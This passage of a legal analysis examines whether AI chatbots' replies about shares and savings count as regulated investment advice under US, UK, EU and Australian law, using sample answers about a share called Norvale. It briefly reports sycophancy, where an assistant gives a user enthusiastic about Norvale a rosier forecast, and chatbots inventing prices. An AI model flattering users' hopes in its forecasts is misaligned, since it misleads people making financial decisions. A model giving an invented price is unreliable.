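### Whether a reply to one person can be a publication

*Lingley v. Seeking Alpha* shows how broadly a modern court will apply the exclusion. Seeking Alpha is a financial website with more than 200,000 paying subscribers. It grades thousands of shares on a scale that includes "Strong Buy" and "Hold", and subscribers can link their brokerage accounts to receive alerts about the shares they own. Two subscribers sued under state law for the return of their fees, arguing that the company was an unregistered adviser. The parties agreed that the state law should follow the federal Act on this point.

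Marrero dismissed the claim in August 2024, though Bloomberg Law's *Seeking Alpha Wins Dismissal of Investment Adviser Claims* (2024) noted that he allowed the subscribers to amend it. He held that a site that updates continuously as news breaks is regular in the word's ordinary sense. The law firm Katten quotes his reasoning on personalisation, which was that the alerts "merely allow the subscriber to filter generally available content". Two people with different portfolios would see different alerts, but anyone who looked up the same share would see the same grade.

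A provider relying on these cases would argue that the publication is the assistant as a whole. The assistant is on sale to everyone and available at all hours, and the provider owns no Norvale shares and has no reason to promote them. Users come and go without forming a lasting relationship of trust. The provider would also say that Lowe kept his exclusion despite the hotline, so answering readers' questions cannot by itself rule out the exclusion, and that a model is in some sense a fixed body of material, with each user's question drawing out part of it.

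The last step is the weakest. Seeking Alpha's grades existed before any subscriber asked for them, whereas the assistant wrote its reply for one person, telling them to put half of their £8,000 into Norvale, and nobody else will read it. It is hard to see how a text with one reader has a general circulation, so the exclusion is hard to apply if the relevant publication is the reply rather than the assistant. Courts have not settled which it is, and most of the disagreement is about that question.

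Assistants also seem to do more than filter, since the models that Bakshi and colleagues tested changed their advice sharply when a client's stated attitude to risk changed. A provider might respond that this makes the assistant resemble a filter with a single setting, but some registered robo-advisers also personalise crudely, using a short questionnaire to sort customers into a handful of portfolios.

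Answer 3 therefore probably does not count as impersonal advice. The provider would have to rely on the other elements of the definition and argue that it is not in the business of advising, or that nobody pays it for advice. These arguments are reasonable but untested.

Answer 2 is much safer. The forecast uses no information about the user, and other people who asked about Norvale would get something similar. It resembles a newspaper column predicting the same price, and a court that followed the purpose of *Lowe* would probably not treat the provider as an investment adviser for it, even though the assistant wrote it on request.

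Given the sycophancy that Zhao and colleagues measured, an assistant that remembers the user's enthusiasm for Norvale may give that user a more optimistic forecast than it would give a sceptic. The forecast would then be personal in a way that neither the user nor the sceptic could see.

Chatbots sometimes invent prices, which could also complicate a provider's claim to the exclusion. The Supreme Court counted it in Lowe's favour that his newsletters contained no false or misleading information. But newspapers make mistakes too, and the test of a genuine publication is mainly meant to catch people who promote shares for their own benefit, so a provider should not lose the exclusion for honest errors alone.

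### Assistants that can see a user's accounts

Some assistants now have far more information about a user than the size of their savings. On 15 May 2026 OpenAI released a preview of a personal finance service in ChatGPT to US subscribers on its Pro plan, and in June it extended the preview to those on the cheaper Plus plan. By November free users had the service too, according to OpenAI's help page *Finances in ChatGPT*.

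Users connect their accounts through Plaid, a company that passes data between banks and apps, and can add their credit report from Experian. ChatGPT can then read their balances, transactions, investments and debts. It shows a dashboard with spending, upcoming bills, net worth and how the user's portfolio is split among shares, bonds, funds, cash and crypto. It can also save "financial memories", such as a loan from the user's parents or a plan to buy a car, and use them in later conversations.

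In an example from OpenAI's launch post, a user asks ChatGPT for a plan to save a little more. Without connected accounts, ChatGPT gives general tips, such as cancelling unused subscriptions. With connected accounts, it looks at the user's spending since February, sets monthly caps of $450 for restaurants and $300 for shopping, and proposes an automatic transfer of $500 a month into savings.

None of that is advice about securities, and most of the questions OpenAI suggests are about budgets, debts and bills. Those about investments are mainly requests for a description, such as how the user's portfolio is allocated. But the launch post also mentions questions about investments among the reasons people come to ChatGPT, and users can type whatever they like. Someone who has connected a brokerage account may well ask whether to sell the securities in it.

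The service is read-only, so ChatGPT cannot move money, place trades or change retirement contributions. The help page also says that ChatGPT is not a fiduciary, a registered investment adviser or a broker-dealer, that its responses are for information and planning, and that users are responsible for their own decisions.

Account access matters most for the publisher exclusion. It doesn't affect whether a reply concerns securities, and it doesn't by itself create compensation. Seeking Alpha kept the exclusion although subscribers linked their portfolios, so linking alone isn't decisive. How the software uses the data matters more. An alert that a share has dropped from "Hold" to "Sell" goes to every subscriber who holds it. A reply that weighs a user's shares against their mortgage, salary and plans for next year has no equivalent that other subscribers could look up.

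The chatbot's inability to trade for users helps OpenAI, because the Supreme Court gave weight to Lowe's lack of authority over his subscribers' funds. But the Court also gave weight to his not dealing individually with subscribers about their investments, and a conversation about a user's own portfolio looks very much like individual dealing.

A regulator could also cite OpenAI's marketing as evidence that the company presents itself as a source of financial advice. OpenAI promises guidance that is "more personal and complete" and reports that its default model scored 79 out of 100 on a personal finance test the company developed with more than 50 finance professionals. The disclaimer is evidence against this, but it can't settle the matter because the Act's definition depends on what a company does. A firm that sold personal share tips for a fee would be an adviser regardless of its terms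 of service.

Cohen (2026) reported in *Osaic's Shannon Reid warns against sharing bank data with ChatGPT* that in November 2026 Anthropic gave Claude a read-only connection similar to OpenAI's. Meta's assistant, Muse, can go further and pay for online purchases by card once the user approves, though buying goods raises no question under the Advisers Act.

### Advice about futures and other derivatives

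Futures are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. They and many other derivatives fall under a different statute, the Commodity Exchange Act, and a different regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Someone who advises others on trading these contracts, as a business and for compensation or profit, is a commodity trading advisor and normally has to register. Norvale shares are not futures, so neither sample answer makes the provider a commodity trading advisor. The category would matter if the user asked about futures on oil or a crypto token.

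The CFTC's test is simpler than the SEC's. The CFTC adopted Rule 4.14(a)(9) in 2000, after a court held that requiring certain publishers to register violated their freedom of speech. Under the rule, an advisor need not register if it neither directs clients' accounts nor tailors its advice to particular clients' positions or other circumstances. The rule does not require a genuine publication or regular circulation, so a provider could still qualify if each reply has only one reader.

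An assistant's prediction that oil will reach $90 a barrel by spring falls within the exemption because it is not tailored to the user. If the assistant instead tells the user to put half of their savings into oil futures, it has used the user's circumstances, and the exemption no longer applies. The provider could still argue that it is not in the business of giving such advice, and the statute separately excludes publishers whose advice is incidental to their business. The CFTC's ban on fraud applies to commodity trading advisors whether or not they are registered.

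### When a broker makes a recommendation

Brokers, who carry out trades for customers, follow a separate set of rules when they give advice. Since 2020, Regulation Best Interest has required a broker to act in a retail customer's best interest when recommending a security or an investment strategy. Caspi and colleagues observe that regulators have not clearly defined "recommendation", but that a communication counts as one if it amounts to a call to action. When the SEC adopted the rule, it also considered whether a message would reasonably influence someone to trade a particular security, and it said that a message is more likely to be a recommendation the more closely it is tailored to the customer.

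A general-purpose assistant that only answers questions does not carry out trades, so its provider is not a broker and the rule does not apply. In a broker's app, answer 3 would be a recommendation under any interpretation. Answer 2 would arguably be one too, because although it doesn't tell the user to do anything, its forecast of a 61% gain may well influence someone who reads it next to a "Buy" button.

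Some brokers now let customers connect outside AI agents that can place trades. Cohen reported that Robinhood began offering this in May 2026. On 23 June, seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), wrote to the SEC's chairman about the practice. They cited disclosures in which brokers say they do not control, supervise, recommend or audit the agents. A customer could therefore act on a recommendation like answer 3 through a registered broker that treats the advice as someone else's, while the agent's developer has not registered.

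A provider would have a weaker claim to be a publisher if its chatbot could trade for customers. Katten notes that Marrero distinguished Seeking Alpha from "auto-trading" services, which dealt personally with subscribers and executed trades for them. An agent that chooses shares and buys them with the customer's money is much closer to a portfolio manager than to Lowe's newsletter.

### What US regulators have said

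SEC officials have raised the question of registration but have not answered it. In a December 2025 speech, Brian Daly, the director of the division that oversees investment managers, left open when an AI system's output is advice and when the system would have to register, according to the law firm Proskauer. On 3 February 2026, he asked the fund industry how securities law should treat AI and again asked whether a model might need to register as an adviser, according to Cadwalader's *Regulatory Developments in Digital Finance, February 2026* (2026).

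Daly seems to have had the industry's own tools in mind. MFDF's *IM Director Daly Delivers Remarks on AI and the Future of Investment* (2026) summarizes a speech about firms using AI to manage investments and to explain funds to investors. Unlike ChatGPT, an AI model that a fund company supplies to its customers already has a regulated firm behind it.

Regulators have also eased the rules for some software that connects users to markets. Chapman and Cutler (2026) describe an SEC staff statement on when certain crypto trading interfaces can operate without registering as brokers. They also describe a CFTC letter of 17 March 2026 that let Phantom, a crypto wallet maker, connect users to derivatives markets without registering as an introducing broker (a firm that passes customers' orders to others). Neither document is about chatbots. The SEC staff's relief also appears not to extend to advice,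 since National Law Review seems to list making investment recommendations among the activities excluded from it.

These statements leave open whether the provider of a general-purpose assistant is an investment adviser. In their letter, Foster and Sherman asked the SEC to explain in writing by 31 July 2026 when an AI agent or its developer must register as an adviser or broker. They also urged the agency to revisit a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive software, which it had withdrawn in June 2025. That proposal covered only brokers and investment advisers, so it would have applied to a company like OpenAI only if the company already met one of those definitions.

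## When UK law treats a chatbot's answer as regulated advice

Suppose the person asking about Norvale lives in the UK. It is a criminal offence there to carry on a regulated activity without authorisation or an exemption, and the maximum sentence is two years in prison. Advising on investments is one of these activities, as defined in article 53 of the Regulated Activities Order 2001.

### Advice on a particular investment

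Article 53 covers advising an investor or potential investor on the merits of buying, selling or holding a particular investment, such as a share, bond, fund unit or option. The adviser must also be acting by way of business, and this condition matters more for chatbots than the rest of the definition.

The word "particular" makes the UK test narrower than the American one. A chatbot that tells a saver to move half their cash into shares hasn't named a particular investment, so article 53 doesn't apply, whereas the SEC's staff would treat the same words as advice about securities. UK law goes further in other respects, because advising people on mortgages or problem debts also needs authorisation. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) points out that chatbots raise the same boundary questions in those areas.

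Chapter 8 of the FCA's Perimeter Guidance Manual (PERG 8) distinguishes advice from information. Information consists of facts and figures, while advice involves an opinion or a recommendation about what to do. Facts can become advice if the speaker selects them in a way that steers the customer, or if the context makes them amount to a recommendation. The High Court took a similar approach in *Rubenstein v HSBC* (2011). A customer asked his bank where to put the proceeds of a house sale, and an employee suggested an investment bond. The bank argued that it had only carried out the customer's order, but the judge found that it had advised him.

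Regulated advice can come from a computer program. The FCA lists interactive software among the ways of giving advice. In *Re Market Wizard Systems* (1998), a company sold a program that told users when to buy and sell options. The court held, under an earlier statute with similar wording, that the company was giving investment advice without authorisation.

Answer 3 therefore looks like advice, because the chatbot tells a potential investor to buy a named share. That is a view on the merits of buying it, even though the chatbot gives no reasons.

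Answer 2 is harder to classify. "Norvale will reach 500p by spring" is an opinion about a particular share, but article 53 concerns the merits of a transaction, and the forecast contains no recommendation to act. Whether it counts as advice probably depends on the user's question. If they asked whether Norvale was worth buying, a predicted gain of 61% amounts to a yes. If they asked what analysts expected and the chatbot set out a range of published forecasts, the reply would be information.

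### A wider test for unlicensed companies

In January 2018 the Treasury narrowed the definition of regulated advice for most authorised firms, so that it covers only personal recommendations. The change let banks and brokers tell their customers more without taking on an adviser's full duties, though the FCA's general conduct rules still applied to what they said. The change didn't extend to unauthorised companies, so their advice can be regulated even when it isn't personal.

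The forecast in answer 2 would not be regulated advice if it came from a licensed broker's chatbot, because it is not a personal recommendation, but it might be if it came from an unlicensed provider. The broker would still have to make sure that the forecast was fair, clear and not misleading.

Answer 3 is a personal recommendation as well as advice in the wider sense. It makes little use of the user's circumstances, but a recommendation can be personal even if the adviser asks only one question. Telling someone what to do with half of their savings also implies that the purchase suits them. The legal exemption for recommendations that a company issues exclusively to the public doesn't cover a reply to one person.

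### Whether advice is the provider's business

Mills summarises "by way of business" as acting continuously and for commercial purposes. For investment advice, a separate Treasury order sets a stricter condition: the company must carry on the business of giving such advice or of other investment activities. The FCA reads this as requiring a business in its own right. Its guidance lists several factors, none of them decisive:

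- how continuous the activity is
- whether it has a commercial element
- its scale
- how large it is in proportion to the company's unregulated activities.

Mills writes that the FCA can regulate an activity whether a bank, a technology firm "or even a dentist" carries it on. A dentist who occasionally tips a share to a patient is not running an advice business, but would struggle to argue that if they gave tips to thousands of patients a day and charged them a subscription.

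Providers resemble the second dentist in scale, continuity and commercial purpose. Their best argument is that recommendations of particular shares must be a tiny fraction of what ChatGPT or Claude writes. A provider could stop giving them without losing much revenue.

This argument is probably stronger in the UK than in the United States. Under the SEC staff's release, giving specific advice often enough can be sufficient to count as being in the business of advising, whereas the UK test requires a business in its own right, which is harder to show. The argument is weaker if a provider builds a separate personal finance service. For example, a UK version of ChatGPT's personal finance service would look much more like a distinct business if it discussed users' shareholdings.

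### Publications and foreign companies

Article 54 of the same order is the nearest British equivalent to the publisher exclusion. It exempts written advice in a newspaper, magazine or other periodical, or in a regularly updated news or information service. The exemption applies only if the principal purpose of the publication or service, taken as a whole, is not to give investment advice or to lead people to trade.

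A general-purpose assistant passes the purpose test easily. Unlike the American exclusion, article 54 does not expressly require advice to be impersonal or to circulate generally, the two requirements that were hardest for the provider to meet under *Lowe*. It is less clear that an assistant is a service of regularly updated news or information. That phrase fits a website that publishes market reports better than a program that writes a new reply for each person, and it fits worst when the model answers from memory without searching. The exclusion also covers only written advice and broadcasts, so a spoken reply might not qualify even if the same words on a screen would.

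Many providers are American and may have another defence. The order exempts advice that an overseas company gives in response to a "legitimate approach", which broadly means the company did not solicit the customer, or did so without breaking promotion rules. Someone in Leeds who opens an app and types a question has arguably made such an approach. A company loses this exemption if it carries on investment activities, such as advising, from a permanent place of business in the UK. Several providers have London offices, but doing research or selling software to businesses there isn't necessarily giving investment advice.

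### Targeted support

Until April 2026, UK firms that wanted to help ordinary customers invest had two main choices. They could give guidance, which explains or narrows down the options without recommending one, or full advice, which is expensive because the firm has to assess each person. Only about 9% of consumers receive traditional regulated advice, according to Mills. Targeted support is a third choice, which lets authorised firms with the right permission recommend pensions and investments to groups of customers with shared characteristics.

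A firm first describes a group, such as customers who have held a large amount of cash for years and have no expensive debts. It then works out a suggestion that should leave people in that group better off, perhaps a low-cost diversified fund. Before giving a customer the suggestion, the firm checks that they belong to the group. It must also make clear that it hasn't assessed all their circumstances. The suggestion is more useful than a list of options, but it is the same for everyone in the group.

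Answer 3 would not fit this scheme because the assistant generated its recommendation during the conversation from one person's savings, with no group or suggestion defined in advance. A firm would also probably struggle to justify putting half of anyone's savings into a single company on the basis of a few shared characteristics. A licensed firm could use a language model to run the conversation, but would need to prevent it from generating its own recommendations.

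Unlicensed assistants can therefore give more personal help than licensed firms offering targeted support. Regulated firms complained about this to Mills, who calls it potential regulatory arbitrage, meaning that a business gains by operating just outside the rules. Mills also acknowledges that assistants could give tailored help to people who can't afford an adviser and get little from a suggestion designed for a group. If AI becomes more reliable, Mills wants the FCA to consider letting licensed firms tailor targeted support to individuals too.

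### The perimeter report of March 2026

In March 2026, the FCA first included general-purpose chatbots in its periodic report on disputed or poorly understood parts of its remit. The FCA wrote that people who use them "aren't receiving regulated advice", because the tools "aren't set up to help consumers with financial advice, research, or decision making". It added that a model a company deploys specifically to give financial advice "likely falls within the perimeter" of FCA regulation.

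The FCA filed its entry on chatbots under issues outside its perimeter. It has a separate heading for areas where it thinks the law should change, such as the exemptions for marketing to wealthy investors. For chatbots, it said its focus was making sure consumers understood which services are regulated.

The entry gives very little legal reasoning. Article 53 does not sort tools by purpose, so the FCA's distinction makes more sense as shorthand for the business test. A company that deploys a model specifically to give advice is plainly in the business of advising, while the provider of a general-purpose assistant may not be. The distinction would also fit article 54, which depends on a service's principal purpose. The FCA did not say which of the two it had in mind. Its opinion doesn't bind the courts, and no UK court seems to have ruled on the question.

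In a June speech, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, the FCA's chief executive suggested that the regulator would not always wait for the law to change (Rathi, 2026). Rathi said that legislation "will never keep up" with technology and gave the example of Buy Now Pay Later loans, which took about six years to come within the perimeter. The FCA intervened before then, using consumer law in 2022 to get four lenders to change unfair terms in their contracts. That method would be less useful for answer 3, because the problem is in the reply and not in the provider's terms of service.

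### What the Mills Review found

Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, led a review of AI in retail finance from late 2025, drawing on 140 written submissions and a consumer survey. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) came out on 6 July and makes seven recommendations for the FCA's board to consider.

Mills sorted uses of AI into five levels by how much they leave to the human, then judged how well existing rules would work at each level. The table gives the judgments for two areas of those rules, the regulatory perimeter and the boundary between advice and guidance.

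| Level | What the AI and the human do | Regulatory perimeter | Advice boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The human uses AI as a tool | Works well | Works well |
| 2. Collaborator | They work together | Increasing complexity | Works well |
| 3. Consultant | AI recommends, the human decides | Emerging pressure point | Increasing complexity |
| 4. Approver | AI prepares an action, the human authorises it | Pressure point | Pressure point |
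| 5. Observer | AI acts within limits, the human monitors | Possible mismatch with the framework | Possible regulatory arbitrage |

Answer 3 belongs at level 3, where Mills saw personalised recommendations that resemble regulated advice but may fall outside the perimeter. Mills expected the rules that make senior managers personally accountable to work well up to that level, but they apply only to firms that the FCA already regulates.

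Human advisers have always made recommendations and left the decision to the customer, and article 53 was written for them. The difficulty at level 3 comes from the kind of company that now gives the recommendations. The law may work better at levels 4 and 5 than the table suggests, because arranging deals and managing someone's investments are separately regulated activities, so a provider whose software buys shares for a customer can't easily say that it only supplied information.

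Mills also warned that business models could change faster than supervision. A provider might start taking referral fees, or let companies pay for a better position in its answers, and end up doing much the same work as a regulated firm before the FCA had responded. Such payments would strengthen the case that the provider is in the business of advising or arranging deals, and the separate rules on financial promotions may also apply.

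The first recommendation was for the FCA to review how people use general-purpose assistants for their finances. Lawyers would examine how the advice boundary works in a conversation, how the business test applies to general-purpose tools, and how the rules on promotions and arranging deals apply when a conversation starts with a question and ends in a purchase. The FCA could then amend its guidance, ask the government to change the regulatory perimeter, or leave both unchanged. Mills wanted the work finished within three to six months, between 6 October 2026 and 6 January 2027.

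The review therefore treated the question as open, even though the perimeter report had answered it firmly four months earlier. The review did not say that the earlier answer was wrong.

### The argument that assistants already break the law

In August, Fatchett challenged the FCA's conclusion more directly in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, a column for the trade publication Professional Adviser. Fatchett had tested the conclusion by asking several widely available AI models for specific financial advice, and argued that it "deserves serious scrutiny".

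Answer 3 shows why the argument is attractive. The FCA would not let an unlicensed human adviser give this reply for a living, and under PERG 8 the medium makes little difference. If the words are advice and the provider makes money from its service, it seems to need authorisation. A warning that the assistant doesn't give financial advice wouldn't settle the matter, because HSBC's description of its own sale did not help it in *Rubenstein*.

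But whether a reply counts as advice is only part of the test. The options program in *Market Wizard* did only one thing, so its seller couldn't cite any other business. An assistant's provider can, and it may also be able to rely on article 54 or the exemption for overseas companies. Fatchett acknowledges "genuine legal complications", which is slightly inconsistent with the "obvious breach" in the column's title.

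Asking a few models for advice can show that they will give it, but the business test depends partly on how often they give it to real users. Only the providers have good data on that. The FCA's April survey suggests that requests are common but doesn't show how many replies named a particular investment.

Fatchett is probably right that assistants sometimes give advice within the meaning of article 53. But the FCA can reasonably doubt that a general-purpose provider carries on a business of advising. The FCA's published position would be easier to defend if it gave that doubt as its reason, because providers could then see what would change its view, such as a dedicated investment feature or commission from brokers.

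### Powers short of a licence

Full authorisation would be a heavy requirement for a company whose product mostly does other things. Mills proposed that the FCA start by monitoring consumers' reliance on AI and talking to providers about their plans, then prepare measures it could apply to specific activities if it found harm.

The main example is the Designated Activities Regime, which Parliament created in 2023. The Treasury designates an activity through regulations, and the FCA can then write rules for anyone who carries it out, without requiring them to become authorised. The government has already used the regime for public offers of securities.

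The Treasury could, for instance, designate the business of using an automated system to answer consumers' questions about named investments. The FCA might then require assistants to show the time of any price they quote, or to tell users that they have no right to compensation. Rules like these could also cover the false price in answer 1. It would be hard to draft a definition that covered ChatGPT but not every search engine and newspaper website.

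Mills also named two other sets of powers that the FCA might ask the government to extend:

- The critical third parties regime lets the Treasury designate suppliers, such as cloud companies, whose failure could threaten the financial system. Regulators then oversee the services that these suppliers provide to financial firms. The regime deals with outages and security, so as it stands it wouldn't help someone who had followed a bad share tip.
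- The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act lets the Competition and Markets Authority impose requirements on the most powerful technology companies and fine businesses that break consumer law. Mills wants the FCA and other sector regulators to have direct powers under it.

Consumer law already applies to providers outside the FCA's perimeter, and Mills accepts that it may sometimes give users redress. The review also cites a caution from the Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales, that how well consumer law works for AI can depend on the context.

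### The FCA's decisions in October and November

Rusu (2026) gave the FCA's response to the review in *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, a speech at a Bloomberg event on 19 October. She asked providers for disclaimers and said the FCA was including six of the seven recommendations in its current work, EconoTimes reported. She also said the boundary between regulated and unregulated advice from AI tools was becoming blurred, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026). On the same day, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice for firms that use AI. These added no new requirements.

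EconoTimes did not identify the seventh recommendation. It could be the perimeter review, given what the FCA said later that week about changing the law. It could equally be the proposal for a public-interest AI service to help people manage money, which would be harder than the others to fit into existing work. Without a perimeter review, the FCA would have no obvious occasion to explain how the business test applies to assistants.

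Three days later, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not advocate legislative change despite the risks of AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). That appears to set aside the long-term part of the first recommendation, since stronger powers for the FCA would need an Act of Parliament or at least new regulations. The Designated Activities Regime would also be hard to use, because the Treasury acts on the FCA's recommendation and has to make regulations for each new activity.

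The FCA can still do much without legislation. Mills noted that new guidance could clarify the perimeter under the existing law. A worked example in PERG 8 of an assistant's reply to a question about shares would address much of Fatchett's complaint. Disclaimers are a weaker substitute. They may correct users' beliefs about their rights, but they don't help providers work out which replies need a licence, and the FCA has no clear power to require them from companies it says it does not regulate.

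The FCA has taken a firmer line on software that acts on users' behalf. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reported that technology companies could come within UK financial regulation as their products become able to arrange borrowing, make payments and take investment decisions for consumers.

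This is consistent with the March report, because the law treats arranging and managing investments separately from advising on them. Two very similar conversations can therefore be treated very differently. If an assistant tells the user to put £4,000 into Norvale, the FCA regards that as unregulated information, even if the user follows the instruction a minute later in a trading app. But if the assistant places the order itself, its provider may need a licence.

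## How the European Union, Australia and India draw the line around advice

The EU, Australia and India all require a licence to advise people on investments as a business, but they define advice differently. In the EU, only a personal recommendation counts as advice. Australia also includes impersonal opinions if they seem intended to influence a decision. India registers advisers separately from analysts, who publish price targets and tips. In each case below, the user lives in the jurisdiction being discussed and Norvale's shares trade on an exchange there.

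### Personal recommendations in the EU

MiFID II, the current version of the EU's investment services directive, defines investment advice as a personal recommendation to a client about transactions in financial instruments, such as shares, bonds and funds. ESMA's *Supervisory briefing on understanding the definition of advice under MiFID II* (2023) divides the definition into five tests, and a service counts as advice only if it meets them all:

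- It contains a recommendation, rather than just information.
- The recommendation concerns a transaction in a particular financial instrument.
- The adviser presents it as suitable for the person or bases it on their circumstances.
- The adviser does not issue it exclusively to the public.
- The person receives it as an actual or potential investor, or as an investor's agent.

Answer 3 meets all five, since it tells one person to put half of their own savings into a named share. The recommendation is probably unsuitable, but it still counts as advice because ESMA looks at whether a reasonable observer would think the adviser was presenting it as suitable. The briefing also treats automated systems as advisers, and it treats free advice the same as paid advice.

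Answer 2 is usually outside the definition because a forecast of 500p is an opinion about Norvale, not about what this user should do, but the context could change that. ESMA accepts that a recommendation can be implicit, such as when a firm highlights one product with the words "people like you tend to buy this product". It also says that a firm cannot escape the definition by ignoring what it knows about a client if the client could reasonably expect the firm to consider it. A user who has just described their savings and asked whether to buy Norvale might reasonably read the forecast as a recommendation that they buy it.

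ESMA classes advice about types of investment, such as buying bonds rather than shares or investing in Japan rather than Europe, as generic advice, which does not need a licence on its own.

### Recommendations to the public

A newspaper columnist who recommends Norvale knows nothing about any particular reader's finances, and readers have no reason to think otherwise. MiFID II therefore does not treat a recommendation as personal if its author issues it exclusively to the public. The previous rules also exempted recommendations issued exclusively through "distribution channels". The EU dropped those words because firms had begun to give personal recommendations over the internet.

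Publishing on a website is still compatible with the exemption, but ESMA says a personalised web page, an email or a private message may not be. A chatbot's reply to one user is much closer to a private message than to a newspaper column.

Price comparison websites are a better precedent for providers. ESMA considers them unlikely to be giving advice when users choose their own criteria and the site shows no judgement about which product they should pick. An assistant that lists every local share with a dividend yield above 5% is doing much the same, unlike one that picks Norvale.

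### The exemption for other businesses

A provider's best defence in the EU is probably article 2(1)(k) of MiFID II. It exempts people who give investment advice in the course of another professional activity that the directive does not cover, provided nobody pays them specifically for the advice. Subscribers to a general-purpose assistant pay mainly for other things. Unlike the American exception for "solely incidental" advice, the EU exemption is not limited to a list of professions.

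ESMA does not examine the exemption in detail, and gives a law or accounting firm as its example. An accountant who comments on a client's shares while preparing a tax return is giving advice in the course of other work. When a user asks only about Norvale, it is harder to identify what other work the advice is part of. As in the UK, a separate paid finance service or commission from a broker would make the exemption harder to claim.

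MiFID II also lets companies outside the EU serve customers who approach them entirely on their own initiative. This is less useful to a provider with a European subsidiary, such as OpenAI, which contracts with its EU users through an Irish company.

### What ESMA has said about AI

In a May statement on how investment firms should use AI, ESMA (2024) said that a firm's management remains responsible for the firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. ESMA addressed the statement to licensed firms and did not decide whether the provider of a general-purpose assistant needs a licence.

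In March 2025, ESMA warned the public in *Using Artificial Intelligence for Investing* that public AI tools can ask users about their finances, goals and attitude to risk, then produce advice that seems tailored to them. It also said that these tools "do not hold any obligation to act in your best interest" and that users may have no access to an ombudsman if something goes wrong.

The warning fits poorly with the 2023 briefing. Advice that seems tailored to an investor's circumstances is close to ESMA's description of a personal recommendation, which normally brings a duty to act in the client's interest. The warning correctly tells consumers not to count on that protection, but it doesn't explain why the provider has no such duty. A footnote says the document is not a legal classification and authorities should assess each service case by case.

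ESMA's consumer guidance in early 2026 concentrated on human influencers. Its factsheet told them not to give advice and to disclose any payments, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *What's up, 2026?* (2026). The Retail Investment Strategy, a package of changes to MiFID II and related laws meant to get more people investing, may be a better opportunity to address chatbots. In August 2026, the European Commission's *Request to ESMA for technical advice on the implementation of the amendments* (2026) started work on the detailed rules. ESMA said in 2023 that it would update its briefing on advice if the package made that necessary.

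### Published recommendations under article 20

An unlicensed blogger who recommends Norvale to the public doesn't need permission under MiFID II, but has duties under article 20 of the Market Abuse Regulation, which applies to anyone who produces or spreads investment recommendations for the public. *Investment recommendations*, a guide from the Swedish financial regulator Finansinspektionen, notes that the EU expanded the rules to cover people who don't make recommendations professionally. ESMA's *Warning For people posting Investment Recommendation on social media* (2024) reminds ordinary social media users that the regulation can apply to their posts.

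People who make these recommendations must say who they are, present the information objectively and disclose any interests that could bias them. A European Commission regulation also requires them to separate facts from opinions, label forecasts and state the main assumptions behind them. Extra duties apply to "experts", who can include people without a licence. According to BusinessNow.mt, ESMA describes an expert as someone who makes recommendations frequently, aims to reach a large audience and claims financial expertise. Experts must give the date and time of any price they mention, which would be a useful rule for chatbots.

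A provider could count as a person who produces recommendations, since the law covers companies and nobody else is the author of the assistant's reply. But article 20 has two relevant limits.

The first is how direct the recommendation is. Austria's regulator, the FMA, explains that an opinion about a future price can be an investment recommendation. But for companies whose main business isn't producing such recommendations, the regulation covers only statements that directly propose a particular investment decision. Answer 3 does that. Answer 2 only predicts a price, so it would probably count as a recommendation if it came from a stockbroker's analyst but not from a general-purpose assistant.

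Article 20 also covers only recommendations intended for the public or for channels that reach it, which excludes a private chat. The provider could cite a similar distinction in the European Commission's (2026) guidelines on the EU's AI Act, under which a chatbot's news summary is not published if only the user who requested it can see it. Those guidelines interpret a different law, so they are only an analogy.

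MiFID II therefore covers private recommendations if they are personal, and article 20 covers impersonal ones if they are public. Neither covers a private, impersonal forecast like answer 2, even if the assistant gives much the same forecast to 10,000 people in a day. A regulator could argue that 10,000 similar replies amount to a publication, but the provider could reasonably respond that no reader sees anyone else's reply. The EU's separate ban on market manipulation could still apply to a false or misleading forecast.

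Some assistants do answer in public, such as Grok, which replies to users' posts on the social network X. If Grok told someone there to buy Norvale, it would be directly proposing an investment to the public, and its provider would find article 20 much harder to avoid.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act requires an assistant that discusses investments to disclose that it is AI, but does not require what it says about investments to be accurate. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. It is presumably obvious to someone who opens ChatGPT, but may not be to a customer chatting with "Anna" on a broker's website. The European Commission confirms that this duty covers general-purpose chatbots, including free ones and those from providers outside the EU.

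Providers must also put machine-readable marks on text and other content that their systems generate. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, gave providers of systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply. The marks help software recognise AI-generated content, but they do not show whether a figure such as the 420p in answer 1 is true.

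A company that publishes AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest, which can include financial developments, has to label the text as AI-generated unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This requirement could apply to an automated market report on a public website, but not to a reply that only one user can see.

The Act's strictest requirements for permitted systems, such as risk management and human oversight, apply to uses it classes as high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* lists the four high-risk uses in the essential services category: public benefits, credit scoring, life and health insurance, and emergency calls. Investment advice isn't among them. The Omnibus postponed the requirements for the listed uses until 2 December 2027. According to Cooley (2026), the amending law took effect on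 27 July, less than a week before the original deadline.

Since February 2025, the Act has also banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. A provider that secretly designed its assistant to pressure users into buying ZED might violate the ban, but an accidental bad tip would not.

### Australia: advice that seems intended to influence

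Australia's Corporations Act defines financial product advice as a recommendation or statement of opinion that is intended, or could reasonably be regarded as intended, to influence someone's decision about a financial product. The definition also covers opinions about a class of products, so telling a saver to move from cash into shares can be advice in Australia even if no company is named, whereas the EU would treat the same statement as generic.

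The Act then classes advice as personal if the adviser has considered at least one of the person's objectives, financial situation and needs, or if a reasonable person might expect the adviser to have done so. All other advice is general. A business normally needs a licence for either kind, but the duties for personal advice are much heavier and include acting in the client's best interests. A firm that gives general advice to ordinary customers mainly has to warn them that it hasn't considered their circumstances.

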